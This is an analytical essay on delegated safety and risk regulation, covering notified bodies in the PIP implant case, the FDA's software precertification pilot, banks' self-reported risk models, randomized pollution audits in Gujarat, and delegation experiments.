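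TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that a notified body could not have discovered the fraud within the tasks the rules gave it, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The rules gave this argument some support, since the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But the directive allowed unannounced visits and tests, and entitled the notified body to any information it needed. The court also held that a notified body must be alert and take all necessary steps when evidence suggests that a device may not comply. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of the notified body's work but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue.

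National courts took years to agree:

- **2013:** the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to PIP's victims. German courts were rejecting similar claims, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.
- **2015:** the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault.
- **2018:** the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to the Paris appeal court.
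- **2021:** the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the company liable, in a separate case. The Paris court found it partly liable in May. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer said the Paris ruling contradicted both the EU court and an appeal court in Versailles.
- **2023:** the Cour de cassation confirmed that the company had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.
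- **2026:** in January the Toulon court ordered final compensation for 371 women, of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expects more such decisions over the next two years.

Lack of expertise does not explain TÜV Rheinland's failure at PIP. The directive already required notified bodies to have enough scientific staff, and each audit team to include someone with experience of the technology. Comparing the gel a factory buys with the implants it makes requires only invoices and simple arithmetic. TÜV Rheinland had the legal right to see what it needed but did not fully use it. It had little reason to look for problems, because PIP was paying it and a certifier known for surprise visits could lose customers. However, the rulings establish only that TÜV Rheinland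 was negligent, not that it held back to keep the contract.

A state inspector might not have done much better. The French health agency had its own powers over PIP and still took more than seven years to find the gel. Fraud is also a special case, because PIP knew better than anyone what it was putting in the implants and used that knowledge to deceive the certifier. Judging whether an honest company's new heart valve is safe takes far more medical skill than checking invoices, and the PIP case is little evidence of how well notified bodies made such judgments.

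In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation, which has applied since May 2021. A notified body must now visit a manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. As a rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Makers of the riskiest devices must usually run clinical studies, and panels of independent experts review the notified body's assessment of some implants. These changes address checking, independence, skill and the standard of evidence, so legislators evidently thought the system had several weaknesses. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

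Many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, so as of 2026 nobody can fully measure what the regulation has achieved. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying it after complaints about cost and delay.

### Vetting the firm instead of the product

Software is hard to review product by product because a developer may update it many times a year. In 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program to test whether it could vet the company and then review each product more lightly. An FDA official told RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to replace occasional checks with continuous ones and make better use of what the agency could learn about an organisation. The idea resembles Downer's second-order regulation, applied to whole companies.

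The design had four parts:

1. In an "excellence appraisal", FDA staff examined how a company built, tested and maintained its software.
2. The FDA decided how much review each new product needed.
3. For products that still needed review, the company would send a shorter application, because the appraisal had covered the rest.
4. After launch, the company would share data on how the software performed.

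The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. To test the idea, staff built mock applications from the appraisal and the shortened review and compared them with the full applications. All the products went through normal review, so the pilot put no patient at risk.

The early results were mixed. The appraisals began as site visits of three or four days, and the FDA found that companies could do much of the work remotely beforehand. But the agency's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that when staff tried to reach the same decisions with less product information, the amount they needed varied from case to case. They found it essential to see the documents showing that a product's clinical evidence matched its intended use.

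According to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), staff collected 250 measures of companies, such as complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. They learned more from these than from the companies' written procedures. Reviewers found summaries of appraisals useful if they were very short or very detailed, but those in between raised more questions than they answered. The FDA had also deliberately started without fixed criteria, so the first appraisals were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

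The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and gave mainly legal reasons. It could not require companies to provide extra information. It could use the new approach only for products that had no equivalent on the market, which left few to test. Any special rules it wrote for one of those products would also have applied to competitors outside the pilot. The FDA concluded that it needed a new law from Congress. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reports that at least one industry group made the same objection during the pilot.

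The report also found that vetting the company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that those checks mattered most for new and higher-risk ones. A new law would not change this, because a well-run company can still make a program that misreads a scan. The FDA could not yet say which low-risk products it could safely approve based on an appraisal of the company alone. The FAA had a similar problem when its trust in Boeing carried over to MCAS.

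The FDA listed as a premise of the pilot that companies with good processes make safer software, but the pilot did not test this. A test would have required appraising both good and bad companies and then counting failures in their products. The FDA picked the nine companies from volunteers, so probably few of them were bad. *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion article by Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues that the idea deserves a second try with more support from Congress.

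Congress chose a narrower remedy in December 2022. A manufacturer may now describe in advance the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves that plan, the company can make the changes without a new application. The company tests and judges each planned update itself, within limits the FDA has set for that product. These limits are much like the ceiling in the formal models. In 2026 the FDA still lists Pre-Cert as completed and reviews software product by product.

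## Banking: data from banks that measured their own risk

A bank that uses an internal model forecasts its own losses, so supervisors can judge those forecasts against the losses that follow. The FDA's precertification pilot lacked such a comparison with later failures.

Those forecasts help set the bank's required capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually want a bank to hold less capital than supervisors want, so the bank gains when its model shows less risk. Supervisors approve each model and can withdraw approval, but the bank builds it, chooses its data and reports the results.

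### Trading risk: a forecast for every day

Value-at-risk is a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on its trading positions. If a bank reports a one-day 99 percent value-at-risk of €10 million, it expects to lose less than that on 99 trading days out of 100. Supervisors call a day with a bigger loss an exception. Under the rules that introduced internal models in 1996, the bank scaled the figure to a ten-day period, typically by multiplying it by the square root of ten, and then multiplied the result by at least three. With a multiplier of three, a report of €10 million led to a capital requirement of about €95 million.

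Supervisors checked the reports by counting exceptions over the previous 250 trading days, about a year, and raised the multiplier for banks that had too many. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | No sign of a problem |
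| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | Bad luck or a bad model |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Almost certainly a bad model |

An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but about 11 percent of the time it will land outside the green zone by chance. An inaccurate model can also pass by chance. If a bank's figures cover only 97 percent of days, and the supervisor rejects models at seven exceptions, the bank will pass 37.5 percent of the time. The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off kept both kinds of error low.

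The multiplier is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because it rises only after a bank has accumulated exceptions. Suppose the accurate figure is €10 million and the bank reports €8 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75. Its requirement is then €95 million, the same as if it had reported accurately. This is roughly what the Committee intended, since it chose the increases to bring a poor model back up to the 99 percent standard. Until the exceptions accumulate, however, the bank needs only €76 million. The threat of losing approval for the model is a stronger deterrent, if the bank believes that supervisors will carry it out.

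A supervisor who could not have built the model can still run this test, because it only compares reported figures with actual losses. The Committee has since replaced the 1996 document, but its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps back-testing and extends it to individual trading desks.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected value-at-risk figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. They overstated their risk in calm years, with 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 after 2009. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 they understated it, with 1.52 exceptions a quarter.

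The crisis surprised banks in general, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity (shareholders' capital) to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. Greater risk-taking shouldn't cause this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk. Reported value-at-risk also responded less to recent market swings when equity was low, which suggests that banks used their freedom over the model's inputs to keep it down.

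To test whether weak banks happened to have models that failed at the wrong moment, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the edge of the yellow zone. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that already has five has less to lose. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. This test is weaker than the comparison over time, because a bank that has just had its fifth exception in a falling market may well have more whatever its motives, and most banks near the line probably come from the crisis years. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger hand-collected sample.

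### Loans: the bank estimates the chance of default

Before Basel II, almost every loan to a company carried a risk weight of 100 percent. At a capital ratio of 8 percent, a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was solid or close to failing. Under Basel II's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Banks on the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. A formula set by the Basel Committee then converts the estimates into a risk weight.

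For a €100 million loan to a large company, with the standard assumptions that the bank would lose 45 percent in a default and that the loan lasts two and a half years, the Basel II formula gives these results:

| Default probability the bank reports | Risk weight | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | €2.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2 million |

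A bank that reports a 0.5 percent probability of default when the true figure is 1 percent holds €1.8 million less capital than it should, a shortfall of about a quarter. The risk weight rises steeply with the probability of default for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones, so small changes in the estimate matter most for the safest loans.

Supervisors will find this kind of error harder to catch than a bad value-at-risk figure, because a trading desk produces 250 results a year and a loan portfolio produces only one default rate. If a bank puts the default probability of 400 such loans at 0.5 percent and the true figure is 1 percent, the supervisor should see about four defaults in a year instead of two. To keep the risk of wrongly accusing an honest bank below 5 percent, the supervisor has to wait for six defaults in a year, and this portfolio will produce that many in only about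 one year in five. Even this is optimistic, because it treats defaults as independent, and they bunch together in recessions.

### Approved and unapproved loans at the same German banks

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies a sample of 1,603 banks, 45 of which applied to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and the changeover could take up to five years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates of default probability determined how much capital it needed for some of its loans, while others still had fixed risk weights even though the bank reported estimates for them too.

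The researchers used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012. The same banks made both sets of estimates, with much the same staff and experience, but a low estimate reduced the capital they needed in only one group.

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate doesn't yet set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
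| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had a loan of each kind from different banks. For the same company in the same year, the reported default probability was 22 to 29 percent lower when it was used to set the bank's capital requirement. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the formula had used actual default rates.

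The crisis doesn't explain this gap well. A model fitted to good years would underestimate defaults in a recession, but the gap lasted through the recovery to the end of 2012. In the same years, these banks' estimates for the other loans were about right or slightly too high.

The understatement also followed the banks' incentives. Banks understated risk most on the safest loans, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks that were short of capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower than stronger banks did, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. The pattern reversed for the quarter of loans that came from the best-capitalised banks. Most of the formal models treat the conflict of interest as fixed, but here it seems to have grown as a bank ran short of capital.

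Behn and colleagues found the problem in new loans. By 2009, estimates for IRB loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new approach, a change supervisors would have noticed. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, but suggest that they may have left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers.

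A more innocent explanation is that a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company tends to offer it the best terms and win its business, so the bank's loans are disproportionately those its model gets wrong. Behn and colleagues accept this may have happened to some extent. But a bank that really thought a borrower was safe would normally charge it less, and these banks charged more, even to the same company in the same year. The evidence on interest rates is thinner than the rest because the researchers had to work them out from repayment patterns and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

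The interest rates suggest that the banks did know more about their borrowers, as the four-step argument says. The banks used that knowledge to set prices, but not all of it reached supervisors. Supervisors didn't receive the interest rates on individual loans, so they couldn't make the comparison that exposed the banks. That was a gap in access, and a reporting requirement could have closed it. Supervisors were also checking hundreds of models one by one, each with too few defaults to prove much, while the researchers could look at all of them together.

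### Different banks rating the same loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower under one agreement. Since 2009, American supervisors have collected estimates of the borrower's default probability every quarter from the largest banks in these syndicates. That probability doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the estimates should be similar.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' risk estimates for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimates were from the median for each loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above.

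Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. For each percentage point by which a bank's main capital ratio was lower, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, which outsiders know little about, than for loans to public ones. Low estimates can't have caused the low capital ratios, because a lower estimate raises a bank's reported ratio. The link also held when the researchers followed the same bank over time, so lasting differences in how banks judge risk don't fully explain it.

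This study measures disagreement between banks, not error. The bank with the lowest estimate could be right, and with an average of only 2.4 reporting banks per loan, the median is a weak benchmark. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital, though they had reason to develop favourable models for later. Plosser and Santos therefore also looked at loan prices. The estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks knew things about borrowers that they left out of their estimates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

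The two studies of loans disagree about which loans were most affected. In Germany, banks understated risk most on the safest loans, while in the American data low capital had a larger effect on the riskier ones. Each team argues that its result is what a bank trying to save capital would do. The German team argues that a small reduction in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe loan, and the American team that a bank needs a larger reduction on a risky loan to save the same amount. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since one study compares estimates with defaults and the other compares banks with each other. But a theory that can explain both patterns gets little support from either. The link with capital is better evidence, because all three studies found it and its absence would have counted against the theory.

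Supervisors have run similar comparisons by giving banks the same test borrowers to assess. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2012, and in 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise with 32 large international banks. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. If each bank had used the typical estimates instead of its own, some banks' capital ratios would have risen or fallen by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 percent, though most would have moved less. The Committee also estimated that up to three-quarters of the differences in banks' average credit risk weights came from differences in what they owned.

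These exercises are an easy way to find banks with unusual estimates, but they can't show whose estimates are right, because many of the test borrowers almost never default. Banks also know they are being tested and may be more careful than usual.

### Honest disagreement and the case for models

Banks reply that their estimates differ for legitimate reasons. One bank may have 20 years of data on German engineering firms while another has five, and a third may know a borrower personally. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) gives this reply some support. It found that nine large American banks often disagreed widely about default probabilities on the same syndicated loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace the disagreement to private information and different credit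 models as well as to incentives. Some disagreement is also useful, since banks that all used one model would make the same mistakes at the same time.

Honest disagreement would explain why banks' risk estimates vary, but it should make some too high and others too low. It doesn't explain why estimates fall when a bank is short of capital, or why estimates in Germany were too low for one group of loans and not for the other.

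The better defence of internal models is that fixed risk weights were worse. When every corporate loan had the same weight, a bank could earn more interest by lending to a riskier company without needing more capital, which pushed banks towards the riskiest loans in each category. German banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 percent compared with other banks, and increased it most to companies with low estimated default probabilities, as regulators had hoped. The approved models were also better at identifying which borrowers would default than those awaiting approval. The banks' knowledge therefore improved the ranking of borrowers, even though the overall level of risk they reported was too low.

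Supervisors could use the banks' ranking and correct the level themselves, because checking the level requires only default records. But one correction for all loans wouldn't work. In the safest quarter of the German IRB loans, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of borrowers defaulted, almost nine times as many. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. The correction would have to vary with the type of loan, which would give banks a reason to change how they classify loans.

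Supervisors could instead build the models themselves. Behn and colleagues expect that this would reduce the bias but doubt that it would solve the problem, because banks would learn what the official model misses and lend accordingly. They had no data on official models to test this prediction. The Federal Reserve uses its own models in its annual stress tests. The European Central Bank chose to inspect the banks' models more closely, and in 2017 it began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

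### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a simpler limit, the output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard fixed weights. For an unsecured corporate loan with a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor corresponds to €5.80 of capital for every €100 lent. The agreement also raised the minimum default probability a bank may use and tightened the rules on how banks make their estimates.

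The German data give a rough idea of what the floor can do. This table divides the IRB loans into four equal groups, from safest to riskiest by the banks' own estimates, and shows the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending. The last column applies the floor to each group separately.

| Reported default probability | Capital from the bank's estimates | Capital from actual defaults | Capital with the floor |
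|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €5.80 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €6.70 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €13.50 |

The floor almost closes the gap for the safest loans, where banks understated risk the most. It closes about half the gap in the second group and does nothing in the other two. In practice it would do less, because it applies to the bank's total, so high requirements on risky loans can offset low ones on safe loans.

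The floor works like the ceiling in the formal models. Supervisors can apply it without understanding a bank's model, because they need only the standard weights, which are simple enough for any supervisor to check. It is therefore a practical answer to the claim that regulators must either match the company's expertise or trust its results.

But the floor brings back some of the crudeness that models were supposed to remove. A bank already at the floor can't lower its capital requirement by moving from a fairly safe borrower to a very safe one, so it may be tempted to choose the riskier borrower for the higher interest. If the bank's low estimates were accurate, the floor also makes it hold more capital than its risks justify. The harm depends on how good the standard weights are.

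Banks lobbied hard against the reforms, and countries have introduced the floor at different speeds:

- **EU:** the floor began at 50 percent in January 2025 and stands at 55 percent in 2026. It will reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans, including those to companies without a credit rating.
- **UK:** the Bank of England has put off the start until January 2027, but still plans to reach the full 72.5 percent in 2030.
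- **US:** under a law from 2010, the largest banks calculate their requirements with both their own models and the standard weights, and must meet the stricter result. In 2023 regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk altogether, but they agreed to rework the plan after banks objected. The double calculation still applies in 2026.

The American rule in effect sets a floor at 100 percent of the standard requirement, so a bank can't use its model to get below it. This removes most of the incentive to understate risk, but also most of the incentive to measure it well.

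## Experiments on testers, pay and checking

The German loan data came close to separating a bank's skill from its incentives, because the same banks made both sets of estimates. But the loans were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations one at a time. In an experiment, researchers can assign testers to contracts at random, which makes it much easier to attribute differences in their results to the contract.

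### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit because it thought official inspections were failing. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the regulator.

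The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Each four-person team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, much like the limit the EU now sets for lead auditors of medical devices, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000, and at those prices some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

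The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them textile plants. A lottery put 233 into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
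3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of the ordinary plants, without telling the auditors or the regulator, so the researchers could compare reported and true readings in both groups. The percentages below are derived from their estimates across eight pollutants.

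| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit (75 to 100% of it), according to the auditor | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to the colleges | 10% | 9% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of all readings as within the limit, or roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Under the reform, the share was about 5 percent of all readings. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they looked plausible. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors at ordinary plants put 73 percent of readings in that narrow band and only 7 percent above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors in the reformed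 system still put 39 percent of soot readings in the band, compared with 14 percent for the colleges.

To check whether the reform simply attracted better auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, using the firms that worked in both groups at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform. A stricter comparison, which measures each firm's reports against the colleges' readings, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to exclude chance (p = 0.12). A firm might also have sent its more careful staff to the plants where someone was likely to check, though that would itself be a response to the checking.

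The auditors who filed false readings knew how to take accurate ones, so the expertise gap had little to do with the failure. The audits failed because of how plants selected and paid the auditors, including a price too low to cover the laboratory work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review had become a formality.

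### Cleaner plants and the cost of the reform

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, where a standard deviation reflects how much readings vary between plants. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the difference. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much of a river's oxygen wastewater will use up, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

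The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator warned plants of closure or ordered their utilities cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. If it had never punished anyone, more honest reports would presumably not have reduced pollution.

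Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, counting the checks, the auditors' work and new pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions and the cost excludes running the new equipment. They also had only two years of data, and they warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

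The trial can't show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every reformed plant got all of them. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and one who relies on plants for future business still gains from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts, but they are weaker evidence than the main result because neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when pay for accuracy began, and auditors at ordinary plants seem to have reported more accurately once the colleges had visited one of their clients.

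### Where someone can take a second reading

The colleges had a fairly easy job. They took samples at the same outlet as the auditor, using the same standard procedure, and compared the two results. Checking a safety assessment for a flight-control system takes far more skill, because the checker has to judge whether the engineers considered the right failures.

Checks also affect deliberate and honest errors differently. The Gujarat auditors knew when they were inventing a reading, so the threat of a check could help deter them, at least in combination with the other parts of the reform. The threat can't deter an engineer who honestly believes that pilots will respond within four seconds, so a random check helps only if it happens to cover her assessment. The House's account of the 737 MAX includes both information that employees kept from the FAA and assumptions that nearly everyone shared.

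An agency could still copy part of the method for aircraft. By late 2016 the FAA had kept only 12 of the 91 certification tasks on the MAX. Redoing a random fifth of the other 79 would have added about 16 tasks, more than doubling the number it did itself. That is a lot of work for an office with 24 engineers, but it would have produced a comparison of the company's and the agency's findings on the same tasks, which no investigator had.

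Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could each audit any textile plant. An authorized representative at Boeing is a Boeing employee and can't be sent to inspect Airbus next year, although the FAA could in principle control her pay and promotion. Frequent reassignment would also deprive assessors of the familiarity with a machine that Downer thinks they need. Duflo and colleagues accept a milder form of this point, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing. Europe's notified bodies look like the closest match to the Gujarat auditors, and a health authority could assign them to manufacturers without requiring them to learn anything new.

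Banks can already check their trading models against actual losses every day at no extra cost. For loans, a supervisor can commission a second estimate of the chance of default, but neither estimate can be tested until enough borrowers have defaulted.

Repeating an AI developer's test can check some of its findings but not others. If a developer reports that its model scored 40 percent on a fixed set of questions, an outsider with the model can run the same questions again. But whether those questions would reveal a dangerous ability is a matter of judgement, and there may be no agreed answer to check that judgement against. The Gujarat bonus treated the colleges' reading as the truth. Testers paid by the same formula in a field where competent people disagree would learn to predict the checker's opinion.

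### Asking an expert or letting the expert decide

The Gujarat trial held the regulator's choice fixed and varied the auditor's contract. Laboratory experiments test whether someone who lacks information hands over a decision when she should according to the formal models. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had pairs play two games. In each, an uninformed player (the principal) either let an informed player (the agent) decide or kept the decision and heard a message from the agent, who was free to lie.

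In the first game, both players did better if the principal kept the decision, even if the message was worthless. Principals almost always kept it, and agents told the truth. In the second game, theory predicts that the message will carry no information, so the principal should delegate. Principals usually did, but a noticeable share kept the decision, and some agents gave them useful information. Lai and Lim call this "under-delegation" and attribute it to the principals' correct belief that agents would be less calculating than the theory assumes.

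Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added the option of limited delegation. Their 466 participants in Amsterdam played as managers and workers. The manager chose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which project suited the circumstances. In three of the four possible situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, one project paid the worker 120 points and the manager 10, and another paid the reverse. The experimenters varied how often this conflict arose.

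| Chance of a conflict | 25% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects allowed, on average, when managers had to delegate | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Managers who kept the decision when they had a choice | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Workers who did not lie when a conflict arose | 2% | 7% | 12% |

Managers gave workers fewer options as conflict became more likely, as the models recommend. A ceiling limits workers in roughly the same way. The limits were needed because workers who were free to choose in a conflict usually took the project that was worst for the manager. But most managers, given the choice, preferred to ask for advice and decide for themselves. This preference rose slightly as conflict became more common, though the rise could be due to chance.

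In their advice, the workers nearly always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing and nearly always lied when they didn't. A successful lie could earn a worker at most 110 points, or 44 cents. Selective lying like this is worse for a regulator than steady exaggeration, which it can learn to correct for. If a company behaves this way, a long record of accurate reports is little evidence that it will report accurately when its interests and the public's diverge.

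When conflict was most common, the standard equilibrium in this game is for the manager to ignore the worker and always pick the same project, which would have earned about 83 points a round. Managers listened anyway and earned less than that on average, as they also did when they had to delegate. At a 40 percent chance of conflict, asking for advice earned managers more than delegating, so their reluctance to hand over the decision wasn't simply a mistake. Dessein's result that delegation beats advice assumes a fixed and known bias, but here the bias appeared only in some situations.

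The details call for some caution because Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof did not register their hypotheses in advance and changed the permitted messages between the two waves, the first of which they ran in 2014. Only the 40 percent condition, in the middle of the table, appeared in both waves, so the contrast between the two ends of the table is less secure than the contrast between either end and the middle.

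People can also receive good information and still use it badly. *Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019) reports an experiment in which an organisation's divisions had to coordinate, while each had needs that only its own manager knew. Participants communicated almost as well as theory allows, but their decisions adapted to those needs less than they should have. The FAA's senior managers similarly failed to make good use of their own specialists' advice when they overruled them on the MAX rudder cable.

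The experiments leave out workload, which probably matters most to a real agency. Managers in these games could decide every case at no cost, and most chose to. The FAA has thousands of findings to make and delegates around 90 percent of them. If people who can decide everything tend to do so even when the other side knows more, staff shortages may explain more of the delegation by real agencies than companies' superior knowledge does.

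## Regulators that kept their own testing capacity

Several American regulators have kept some of their own testing. Government laboratories check batches of vaccine, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work full-time at nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve forecasts large banks' losses with its own models. John Downer has made the fullest case that outsiders can't test a complex technology, and if he is right, none of this work should be much use.

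### Downer's argument against outside testing

Downer's early work on the FAA rested on hands-on knowledge. In *Trust and technology*, the version he published in a journal in 2010, he calls the regulator's lack of it an "inevitable epistemic barrier". His later work, in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), and the book *Rational Accidents* (2024), makes a more radical argument about the limits of testing itself:

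1. Regulators expect a safety-critical aircraft system to run for an average of at least a billion hours between failures.
2. One system would need more than 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and testing many copies at once doesn't shorten this enough.
3. Engineers therefore test the parts to a lower standard and rely on backups. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.
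4. This multiplication works only if the parts really are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so one flock can stop two engines.
5. The tests also have to match real conditions in every way that matters, and nobody can list all the ways. A small mismatch hardly affects a claim about 10,000 hours but can ruin a claim about a billion.

Yet jetliners seem to reach this standard. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs very slowly, collect a great deal of flying experience and learn from each failure. Concorde, which broke with the usual design, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than that of ordinary jetliners. In a later essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he adds that these practices depend on judgements that outsiders can never fully audit or enforce, such as whether a new design is only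 a light modification of an old one.

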